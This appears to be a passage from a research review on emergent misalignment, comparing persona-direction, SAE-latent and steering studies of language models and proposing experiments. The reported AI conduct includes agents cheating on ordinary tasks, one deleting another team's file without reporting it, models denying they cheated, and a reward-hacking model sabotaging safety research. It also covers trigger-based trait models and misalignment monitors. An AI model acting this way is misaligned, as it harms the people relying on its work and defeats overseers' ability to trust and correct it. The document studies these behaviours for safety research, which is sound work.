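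They attribute this to compensation. Suppose fitting the harmful data requires a projection of 3 onto the persona direction, and steering subtracts 4. The model then has to learn weights that produce a projection of 7 before steering, so when the steering stops, the projection is 7 instead of 3. Projecting the direction out creates no pressure to compensate, because the component is zero whatever the model learns.

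Drake and Eberstadt conclude that working against the persona direction is useful when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, but can backfire when it is obvious, as in bad medical advice. Nadaf's results don't fit that rule, since projection prevented misalignment from openly reckless financial and sports advice. The difference between subtracting the direction and projecting it out more likely explains the conflicting results. Nadaf also argues for this, citing the medical model in which projection reduced misalignment, but that projection came after training and in a larger model. Projecting the direction out while training the 7-billion-parameter model would show whether this explanation is right.

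Drake and Eberstadt also measured a rough analogue of departure, the difference in activations between the chat model and its base model. Every fine-tune of the chat model moved strongly back toward the base model, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, whether the training code was secure or insecure. Only the adapter trained on insecure code also moved toward the persona direction. It gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a model trained on the same data with all its weights updated. Losing some effects of post-training was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. This is only indirect evidence against the departure reading, because the base model already contains something like the Assistant Axis. Some of the movement may also reflect format, since every model was trained on plain text without chat formatting.

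### The missing arms

The most important missing experiment is to block movement along the assistant direction during harmful fine-tuning while leaving the rest of the misbehavior subspace free. Ordinary projection would be a poor way to do this. It sets the projection onto the assistant direction to zero, but the default assistant's normal value is probably well above zero, so the intervention would itself push the model away from the assistant. A better rule holds the projection at the default's average value, $\mu$:

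$$h \leftarrow h + (\mu - h \cdot a)\,a.$$

This resembles activation capping, except that it also prevents the projection from rising. It shouldn't cause the compensation that Drake and Eberstadt saw, because training can't change the projection at that layer.

The injection experiment should also test the components of the leading direction separately. Nadaf added the whole direction, so the 45.4% may include an effect of pushing the model away from the assistant. If the cosine of 0.565 describes that direction, a dose of 0.30 consists of 0.17 along the assistant direction and 0.25 at right angles to it. Researchers should add each component alone to the original model, then both together.

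The readings predict different results, assuming that the assistant direction has no moral component of its own:

| Arm | Good-versus-bad | Departure, line version | Departure, permission version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the assistant component fixed during harmful fine-tuning | Misalignment stays near 27.7% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Add only the assistant component, pointing away from the assistant | Near zero | Rises with dose | Rises only if the new characters are harmful |
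| Add only the remainder | Rises with dose | Near zero | Near zero if the model stays in its default persona |
| Add both | Rises with dose | Rises with dose | Rises with dose |

Only the permission version predicts a strong interaction, in which either part alone does little harm and both together do a lot. But the dose curve is so steep that the same pattern could appear without an interaction. Even the complete direction produced only 19.8% misaligned answers at a dose of 0.25, and between 0.3% and 5.6% at 0.17. So two parts that were equally potent for their length would look weak alone and strong together. Testing each part over the full range of doses and comparing the parts at equal lengths would avoid mistaking a steep dose curve for an interaction.

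Four additions would address the remaining gaps:

- A removal arm with a subspace built from harmless characters would test departure without harm in the contrast.
- A removal arm with the style subspace would serve as a usage-matched control.
- Removing the orthogonalized subspace after training would show whether it also accounts for the 36% reduction.
- A role-play test in every arm would show whether the model can still play both harmless characters and villains.

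## Checking what harmful fine-tuning adds and what it removes

The experiments so far start with a direction the researcher has already chosen. Another method is to compare a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and look for the features that changed most. Features for harmful speakers should rise if fine-tuning mainly makes the speaker worse, while features for the default assistant persona should fall if it mainly moves the model away from that persona. Both changes occur, and it is harder to find out which of them cause the misbehavior.

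### How the comparison works

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits activations into many parts, called latents, that are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Theirs had 2.1 million latents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and record each latent's average activation. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts likely to bring out misbehavior.
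2. Rank the latents by how much they rose or fell.
3. Steer with the latents that changed most. A latent helps to cause the misbehavior if adding it makes the original model misbehave and subtracting it makes the fine-tuned model behave.
4. Interpret those latents by reading the texts on which they are most active.

Steering is essential because a latent that changes a lot doesn't necessarily have much effect on behavior. Vetter and colleagues repeated the procedure on open models and found no correlation between the size of a latent's change and its effect on behavior.

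The comparison also needs a benign fine-tune on the same subject. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises a latent for medical terms from 1 to 4 and a latent for sarcasm from 1 to 3, while fine-tuning on good medical advice raises the medical latent to 4 but leaves the sarcasm latent at 1. The medical latent changes most relative to the original model, but only the sarcasm latent differs between the two fine-tunes.

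### Latents that rise

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. They then took the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most and kept the ten that steered misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest was the "toxic persona" latent, which is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona and on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o makes the model answer like a comically evil character. The rise in this latent's activation alone separated all of the team's misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones.

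The other nine latents are less clearly about badness. Six concern sarcasm, satire, understatement or harsh reviews, and three concern fiction or first-person narration. A latent for first-person prose has no obvious moral content, yet adding it makes GPT-4o misbehave. The departure reading explains this easily, since narrators and fictional characters aren't assistants. But these latents have more similar directions than random latents do, so the narration latent may have this effect because of something it shares with the toxic persona latent.

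The toxic persona latent fits the good-versus-bad reading better. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehavior appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation was also higher in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive than its control and more willing to remove safety oversight. Nobody measured its distance from the assistant persona, so it may also have departed from that persona to some degree.

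Different latents also produce different kinds of misbehavior. Adding the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a satire latent increased factual errors. A direction computed from average activations could mix several of these latents.

### Latents that fall

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post by Tom Dupré la Tour, applies the same procedure to the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Seven of the ten that best restored good behavior concern explaining things, giving advice or answering in a question-and-answer format. The other three concern sad news, quotations in official announcements and formal documents.

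The latent that fell most was also the most effective. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% across the misaligned models, while the other restoring latents increased incoherence. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" latent. It is the most active latent on the marker that opens each assistant message, and ranks ninth among latents that are more active when the model answers as the assistant than as a user. GPT-5 described answers steered toward it as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and answers steered away from it as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

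Those descriptions resemble the two ends of the Assistant Axis, where Lu and colleagues found analysts and consultants at one end and bards and bohemians at the other. The two studies used different models, so the resemblance is only in meaning. Nobody has compared the two directions within one model.

### Why there are probably two causes

Adding the toxic persona latent to a well-behaved model causes misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduces misalignment. For many of the assistant latents, adding the latent to a misaligned model realigns it, but subtracting it from the original GPT-4o causes little misalignment.

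If misalignment depended only on how strongly the model plays the assistant, weakening the assistant latents should have been enough to cause it. The permission version's formula for the harm rate explains the asymmetry. With invented numbers:

| Model | Share outside the default | Harm rate of the characters | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Misaligned fine-tune | 50% | 60% | 30% |
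| Misaligned fine-tune, assistant restored | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Original, assistant weakened | 50% | 2% | 1% |

Restoring the assistant persona in the fine-tuned model almost eliminates misalignment, but weakening it in the original model creates very little, because the original model's other characters are mostly harmless. This explanation also fits Nadaf's finding that removing a reckless-writer subspace during training prevents misalignment.

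But on the same numbers, if adding the toxic persona latent to the original model changed only which characters appear, 1.2% of answers would be misaligned. Steering produces more misalignment than that, so adding the latent probably displaces the assistant as well. Dupré la Tour speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

The good-versus-bad reading can also explain the asymmetry. If the toxic persona latent represents badness and the assistant latents suppress it, weakening the assistant latents does little in a model with no badness to suppress. The result therefore counts against the line version of the departure reading, but is compatible with the permission version and the good-versus-bad reading.

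GPT-4o has many assistant latents, so if one is weakened, the others may still maintain the persona. Weakening several at once would be a fairer test. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment, so polite but dangerous medical advice might not qualify. Restoring the assistant latent removes the villainous persona but may leave some of the bad advice.

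Harmful fine-tuning probably does more than undo refusal training. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Beforehand, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model did. If misalignment were only a lack of refusal training, this version should have been broadly misaligned from the start.

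### The same changes in open models

Vetter and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice and compared each with a benign fine-tune. In all four, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and assistant identity fell. But most of the features that changed concerned things like prompt structure or particular tokens.

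The team then steered with about 30 features per model, and about 20% of them could cause misalignment. A "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the most effective fine-tuning. Random features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment (their best rates averaged at most 0.2%), so steering with just any feature doesn't produce the effect.

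Strengthening the suppressed features reduced misalignment. In models misaligned by training on medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant cut Llama's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty cut Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. Unlike OpenAI's latent, these features did not reduce incoherence. Vetter and colleagues did not test whether weakening assistant features makes a well-behaved model harmful, so they replicated only half of the asymmetry.

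They also chose the features by hand, favoring descriptions that mentioned harm, mockery or safety. Their results show that villainous features can cause misalignment but provide little evidence about whether harmless ones can. Steering with features for pirates or poets would be a better test of that. Weckauff and colleagues found some misaligned fine-tuned models that do harm but still generate descriptions of themselves as aligned, so not every misaligned model loses the assistant's identity.

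A further experiment suggests that villainous content alone isn't enough to cause misalignment reliably. The web documents that most strongly activate the harmful features often involve villains, domination or mockery, but training on them did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the team reformatted them as answers to prompts. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents did. In Gemma 3, these pairs produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random documents. One interpretation Vetter and colleagues offer is that harmful fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. The model would then keep the role but play it with a different character.

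### How far the other characters move

These feature comparisons don't show whether the model's other characters change along with the assistant. A small exploratory project in August 2026 looked at this by extracting role vectors and the Assistant Axis from misaligned fine-tunes and from the models they were fine-tuned from. Each model family had only three to five fine-tunes and between 48 and 200 shared roles, and only the Qwen family had enough fine-tunes for a meaningful significance test. The project included two control fine-tunes, one that stayed aligned and coherent and one that wasn't misaligned but became incoherent because of a mismatched prompt format.

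In every fine-tune, including the aligned control, the role vectors mostly moved together in one direction. A shift shared by all the characters is therefore not in itself a sign of misalignment.

The assistant's movement relative to the other characters was more informative. If $u$ is the original Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\delta_r$ is the movement of role $r$, the assistant's excess is

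$$\xi = \delta_{\text{assistant}} \cdot u - \operatorname{median}_r(\delta_r \cdot u).$$

If a typical role moves by −2 along the axis and the assistant moves by −5, the excess is −3. In every family, misalignment grew as the excess became more negative. This ordering almost always held when the team recomputed the excess with random halves of the roles.

This is fairly direct evidence that departure accompanies misalignment, but three to five fine-tunes per family are too few to establish a reliable trend. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* showed that the effect itself varies between training runs. More intensive training could also increase both misalignment and the assistant's excess without one causing the other.

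The Assistant Axis rotated as well. Because the axis is the default activation minus the average role vector, moving every vector by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Only the default's extra movement, $e$, alters it:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + e.$$

With $A_{\text{old}} = (5, 0)$, an extra movement of $(-2, 0)$ shortens the axis but doesn't turn it. An extra movement of $(0, 3)$ turns it by 31 degrees without changing the default's relative position along the original axis.

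The incoherent control's axis rotated as much as the misaligned models' axes, so rotation can show that the assistant has changed, but it doesn't measure badness. Unless incoherence took the model outside persona space, the control is also evidence against the distance version of the departure reading, which predicts that a large move in any direction within that space leads to harm.

Misalignment could arise because every character becomes worse or because the model plays a bad character more often by default. The project found that the average misalignment rate across prompted roles did not significantly track the general rate, which is weak evidence for the second explanation. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama, where the shift did not align with the difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

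### Harmless training also moves the model

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) also found a common direction of movement. They tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in how far the fine-tunes moved (the abstract of the paper's first version gave 65.5%). Overlap among the trait directions inflates this figure. With the same directions, random movements would give less than about 54.5% in 95% of cases.

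A model that moves along this axis mainly becomes less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The axis therefore combines a moral change with a loss of helpfulness, a trait typical of the assistant. Benign training also moves models along it. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the model 72% as far as the reckless ones did. But across the four models, misalignment was at most 0.46% after sensible answers and between 7.4% and 26.4% after reckless ones.

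The pattern across all seven traits was much more informative than position on the main axis. The team built monitors to detect checkpoints, or saved stages of training, with misalignment above 6%:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |

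The evil vector raised many false alarms, so movement along a direction named for badness is weak evidence of harmful behavior. Tracking changes in style is not enough to detect harmful behavior either, since a monitor based on seven style directions, including formality, humor and warmth, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

These error rates apply to models like those used for calibration. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the seven-trait monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until the team recalibrated it, and still missed 16.4% afterward. The training method can also reverse which way a model moves. In the insecure-code experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, a minimal adapter moved the model toward the misaligned-persona direction, with a cosine of 0.17, while updating all the weights moved it slightly away, with a cosine of −0.10. Comparisons between fine-tunes should therefore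 hold the training method fixed.

### Characters that become coarser and less stable

Costa and Vicente propose a third possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play roles. They call this "persona-model collapse" and suggest that the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and misalignment may blur together. The model could also shift toward a darker character at the same time. A shared misbehavior direction might then partly measure damage to the model's characters, not just badness or departure from the assistant persona.

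Costa and Vicente gave their moral questionnaire to four models, which answered its 30 questions ten times as each of 100 characters. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time originally, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers also became less repeatable. Ratings for the same character and question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none originally. GPT-4o still completed a simple lookup task perfectly, so it hadn't lost the ability to follow instructions.

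Much of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. "Collapse" may also be too strong a word. The differences between characters' average answers grew by 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code, but they should presumably have shrunk if the characters had blurred together. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (2026) that the geometry of personality traits stays highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes.

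One of Costa and Vicente's results counts against the idea that a toxic character simply takes over. The original models' ratings for care and fairness fell when they played toxic characters, but those ratings stayed high when the versions fine-tuned on insecure code answered without a role.

Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions the characters' activations vary along, using the participation ratio:

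$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. At the final layer of Qwen3-235B, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5% from the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged across all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was only about half a percentage point.

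The August role-vector project found the opposite. The participation ratio and two other measures of dimension rose in every fine-tune, including the controls. The methods differ in several ways:

| | Costa and Vicente | August role-vector project |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Final token of the prompt, before the answer | Average over responses in character |
| Characters | 1,000 | 48 to 200 per family |
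| Models | Qwen3-235B, one fine-tune of each kind | Several model families, three to five fine-tunes in each |
| Where the change appears | Clearest in the final layers, beyond the benign control | In every fine-tune, including the controls |

The choice of tokens may explain much of the disagreement. A prompt's final token reflects how the model represents a character before it answers, while a response average also reflects what the character says. Erratic answers would add variation in many directions. Adding 1 to each variance in the example above, for instance, would give variances of 10 and 2 and raise the ratio from about 1.2 to 1.4. Less stable characters could therefore raise the dimension of response averages even if the dimension of the underlying representations fell. Computing both measures on the same fine-tunes would test this explanation.

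### Distance from the training data

A misaligned model's behavior also depends heavily on the question. Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activations over the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far 822 test prompts were from that average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average received more harmful answers. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

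Distance predicts individual answers less well than this suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes noise. They also reported the best layer for each model, although the pattern held across many layers.

They argue that the result rules out a general evil persona as the full explanation, because models they simply told to be evil had an average correlation of only −0.08. But the correlation differed greatly between models. It was 0.69 in Gemma 3 and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was as strong as in the fine-tuned version. A persona can also depend on context. Questions that resemble the training data may bring out the character that gave the training answers, while other questions leave the default assistant in place. In the permission version, the share of responses outside the default would then vary from prompt to prompt.

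A question's distance from the training data does not explain changes in harm when the question's meaning stays the same. Appending a few random tokens to a question can change how harmful the answers are, but these changes barely correlated with distance (−0.06 to −0.12) in the three fine-tunes Li and colleagues tested. Their correlations with a difference-of-means misalignment direction were 0.34 and 0.69 in two Qwen models, but −0.06 in Gemma 3. So in some models, the direction provides information about behavior that distance does not.

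Anyone measuring projections before and after fine-tuning should use the same prompts both times and report results separately for prompts that are similar to the training data and prompts that aren't. Otherwise, a low average projection could mean only that the test prompts were unlike the training data.

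## Choosing behaviors that separate the two readings

Researchers can test a shared misbehavior direction without new fine-tuning by measuring its projection on responses from the two mixed cells of the earlier table. One cell is for harm done in the assistant's ordinary voice, and the other is for harmless conduct by some other character. Responses that fit either cell are hard to find, because most ways of making a model misbehave also change how it talks, and many odd characters also do some bad things.

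### What a test item needs

A good item pairs one question with four answers. Suppose a user's brake pedal feels soft, and the user asks whether to drive to work anyway. In the default answer, the assistant advises against it and recommends a mechanic. In the harmful answer within the assistant persona, it says in the same calm tone that soft pedals are normal in cold weather. In the harmless answer outside the persona, a pirate forbids the trip. In the harmful answer outside the persona, a villain urges the user to take the motorway. The question should stay fixed, and the answers should have similar lengths and formats, because subject, length and format also shift the activations. None of the answers should come from the data used to build the direction.

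Harm and character need separate labels. The character judge can use the criteria from Lu and colleagues' judge. The harm judge should be given only a plain paraphrase of the advice, so that an accent or an insult can't affect the score.

When a system prompt tells the model to slip dangerous errors into its answers, the model is playing a saboteur, even if the text looks ordinary, so the answers aren't clean examples of harm done within the assistant persona. One remedy is to remove the system prompt and run the finished answers through the model again, much as Nadaf did with identical text. This measures how the model represents text it reads, which may differ from how it represents text it writes, so a result that holds in both cases is more convincing.

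The model must also be able to identify the harmful answers as harmful. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from summer 2026, Evans suggests that weaker models show less emergent misalignment after training on insecure code partly because they don't understand what is malicious about it. Similarly, an error that a model can't detect shouldn't register on a direction for badness. Researchers can ask the original model, in a separate conversation, whether each answer is harmful, and set aside the harmful answers it fails to identify. Misaligned fine-tunes are unsuitable for this check. The six that Weckauff and colleagues trained all overrated the harm in harmless answers and underrated it in harmful ones.

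### Bad advice from models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff and colleagues' models are a good source of harmful answers that may still be in character. The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and a judge model scored the answers for harm. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

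| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The harm rates are based on the worst of ten answers to each question, so they overstate how often a single answer is harmful. If every question carried the same risk, the legal model would reach its 92% rate with only 22% of its answers being harmful, since $1 - 0.78^{10} \approx 0.92$. Many of its answers may therefore be harmless, and researchers who use these models should sort answers individually instead of treating all of a model's answers as harmful.

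In another test, the team showed each model its own answer beside an alternative of opposite harmfulness and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but 14% when it was very harmful. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The two groups also split in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply.

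The label of in or out of character has to come from a model's answers, not from whether it calls itself aligned. Both descriptions in the choice task are of AI systems, so a model that picks the misaligned one still identifies as an AI. A model that picks the aligned one could also answer some questions like a thug.

In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues also found that, within every model, the direction that predicts harmful behavior was nearly at right angles to the one that predicts self-assessment. A model can therefore represent the harm in its behavior separately from its self-assessment. But neither direction measures departure from the assistant persona, and the team didn't compare them with the Assistant Axis. A useful next step would be to remove the security and legal models' harmful answers that a character judge says don't sound like the assistant,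 then measure the projection of the rest onto the shared misbehavior direction. If that direction tracks departure from the persona, the projection should be low.

The models that call themselves misaligned may have partly departed from the assistant persona. When Weckauff and colleagues trained them further on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, the models gave fewer harmful answers. Training on examples in which the assistant denies being conscious had a similar effect. In both datasets the assistant talks about itself as an AI, which the researchers suggest may reinforce the standard assistant persona. This explanation is uncertain because a third dataset, about self-awareness, didn't have the same effect.

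### Evil characters and incorrect advice

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on two sets of answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. A model with a system prompt telling it to be evil wrote one set. The other set contained incorrect advice with no particular character. Models trained on the evil character's answers became clearly misaligned but kept their scores on a general-knowledge test. Training on incorrect advice lowered those scores but left models near zero on misalignment.

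Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes more from learning a character than from learning bad content. This seems to favor the departure reading, but their evil answers differ from the incorrect ones in malice as well as in character. Of the four cells, they compared the villain with the bad adviser but did not test the pirate, a harmless character. Training on a kindly or poetic character would test that case.

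The near-zero score also depends on what counts as misaligned. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical. They excluded answers that were merely incorrect. By that rule, the calm advice about soft brakes isn't misaligned, and almost no answers would fall in the cell for harm in character. Soligo and colleagues found broad misalignment after training the same Qwen model on bad medical advice, but they used different data and a different scoring rule.

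The good-versus-bad reading could be about harmful effects or harmful intentions, so a test set should record the two separately. If careless advice has a low projection onto the direction and deliberate sabotage in the same polite tone has a high one, the direction tracks malice. That would still count against the departure reading, because the tone and role are the same in both cases.

### Sycophancy and confident fabrication

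Su and colleagues trained models on sycophantic and fabricating characters in the same way. Both traits spread to subjects outside the training data, and the models expressed them more strongly than they expressed evil. An assistant that flatters or makes things up is still recognizably an assistant, so these traits may be easier to learn without giving up the role. The strengths of the traits are only loosely comparable because the judge scored each trait on its own scale.

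Sycophancy is a useful test only when agreeing with the user does real harm. Praise for a mediocre poem barely counts as harm, so the good-versus-bad reading predicts a low projection for it. Agreement with a user who plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine is a much better test case. A sycophantic answer may also show more eagerness to help than the default assistant's answers do. If so, its projection should be below the default's if the direction measures position along the line away from the assistant, and above it if the direction measures badness.

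Items for fabrication should separate invention from honest error. Questions about nonexistent court cases or drug trials work well if the default assistant says it can't find them. The harmful answer then gives a confident summary and a citation. The same invented detail would be harmless in a short story, so fiction is a good control for whether the direction responds to false statements even when they're harmless.

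Su and colleagues' triggered models can provide matched answers. The team trained them on 500 examples in which a trigger word comes before the question and the answer shows the trait, mixed with 500 ordinary examples. The trait then appeared strongly after the trigger and stayed near its baseline otherwise. A sycophantic model trained this way can produce a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question with the same weights, so differences between models can't explain a difference in projection. The trigger will also affect the activations, so the comparison needs a second model whose trigger doesn't change its answers.

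### Cheating on assigned tasks

Agents, models that carry out multi-step work with tools, provide examples of harmful conduct that nobody asked for. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%.

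Current frontier models therefore cheat during ordinary work, without a villainous prompt. But Gray Swan's rates don't show where the agents' activations lay. An agent that cheats could be near its default persona or far from it, particularly late in a long task. Anyone can check this in open models by recording their activations. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

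A run with cheating should be compared with an honest run by the same agent on the same task. Commands and code differ from chat in format, and that difference can itself change a misalignment direction. The agent's statements afterwards may be easier to compare, because they are ordinary chat text, like the responses used to find most of these directions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five frontier models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A polite denial of this kind is harmful but still in the assistant's ordinary voice.

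Cheating is harder to interpret than the other behaviors because it may not come from any persona. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans guesses that models currently have little agency apart from their personas. He makes a possible exception for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It may be "not fully integrated with the persona", he says, as if the assistant found itself doing it. If he is right, cheating might project only weakly onto a direction that represents how bad the *speaker* is. A low projection would therefore be consistent with both the departure reading and the good-versus-bad reading.

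Some evidence suggests that cheating affects the persona. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became more broadly misaligned, even trying to sabotage safety research. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona latent was more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat. But both results come from models trained on cheating, and an agent that takes an occasional shortcut may be different. Cheating is worth including in the test set, but the conclusion shouldn't depend on it alone.

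### Kind characters, poets and historical figures

Benevolent characters are the best test in the other mixed cell. An angel or a selfless healer is at least as good as the default assistant, so the good-versus-bad reading predicts a projection at or below the default's. The line and permission versions of the departure reading predict a projection well above it, provided that the character is far from the assistant, which a healer who sounds like a doctor in a clinic may not be. Researchers should therefore keep only characters that the judge labels as full role-play, and check how far each one has moved along the Assistant Axis. The most useful pairs are equally far from the assistant but morally opposite, like the angel and the demon.

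Poet and bard personas rarely do harm, but a direction might respond to their verse rather than to the persona. As with the Assistant Axis, testing the direction on a poem by the default assistant and on plain prose by a poet persona would check for this.

Historical personas need more care. According to Evans, the model his team trained on archaic bird names also expressed some 19th-century views about women, so not all of its answers are harmless. The same training data produces the persona in only some models.

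Evans describes another experiment that suggests a cleaner comparison. His team fine-tuned a model on about 90 harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. The model then identified as Hitler and expressed his politics, which the training data never mentioned. The same method worked with US presidents. Researchers could train one model on facts about a dictator and another on the same number of facts about a gentle composer. Both datasets would be harmless and both models would take on a named human identity, so they should depart from the assistant persona by similar amounts. Their projections onto the shared direction should therefore be similar if it tracks departure, and far apart if it tracks badness.

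### Coarse language

Swearing seems like an ideal harmless departure from the assistant persona, since a profane answer can be as accurate as a polite one. Hunter tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025). Hunter had a model add swear words to helpful answers about Wikipedia topics while keeping the facts. Two models then screened out rewritten answers with other problems, such as hostility toward the reader, which left about 2,000 for fine-tuning.

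The fine-tuned model lost much of its polite persona but stayed mostly harmless. Its answers included wishes for conversations about *Breaking Bad* and for a body to see the things it had read about. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed a global minimum wage or extreme redistribution of wealth. Hunter read the 75 answers that the judge model had scored as most misaligned and apparently marked only 10 as clearly malicious and 2 as selfish (the post gives the first figure as "1075", presumably a garbled "10/75"). One harmful answer was a request for help in tracking down a woman who had run away from the speaker. Hunter found that all the answers, including the harmful ones, suited the kind of person who swears a lot.

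This supports the permission version's account of behavior. It also shows that coarse language isn't morally neutral for a model. People who swear at strangers in pretraining text are probably more hostile than average, so a moderately raised projection for profane answers would fit either reading. A courteous character from another century is a safer choice for testing departure from the persona without badness, and profanity can be a separate category.

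In a later draft paper, Hunter extracted steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The profanity vector grouped with one from a model trained on malicious code. The average of those two was nearly perpendicular (100 degrees) to the average of two vectors from models trained on bad medical advice. At first sight this is the pattern the departure reading predicts, because the vector for a mostly harmless character is closer to the one for a malicious character than to those for a bad adviser.

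The comparison has a serious confound, though, because Hunter trained both the profanity model and the malicious-code model, while other groups trained the medical ones. The vectors may therefore group by training setup. Financial and sports advice formed a third group, separate from medical advice, but Nadaf found that fine-tunes on all three share a direction. Hunter also reports a dominant shared component in the draft's introduction but argues against one in the results. Projecting the profanity model's harmless answers onto an independently built misbehavior direction would be more informative than comparing these vectors.

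### Harmless training data and its side effects

The answers about excrement in Bostock's *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* also appear to depart from the assistant persona harmlessly. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), which reports the mystical variation, concludes that the answer to Bostock's question seems to be no. A commenter on Bostock's post argued that someone who replies "dog poo" when asked what is on a pavement is a little more likely than average to misbehave in other ways. Evans makes a similar point about models trained to have terrible taste, since recommending the worst film ever made is about the most harm a malicious character can do when someone asks for a film.

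Models like Bostock's are therefore a poor source of harmless answers given outside the assistant persona. If those answers had a high projection, either reading could explain it. The projection could reflect the odd persona, which would fit the departure reading, or training could have made the speaker slightly hostile even though it was behaving well at that moment, which would fit the good-versus-bad reading. Characters that the original model plays on request avoid this problem because the prompt can specify that the character is kind.

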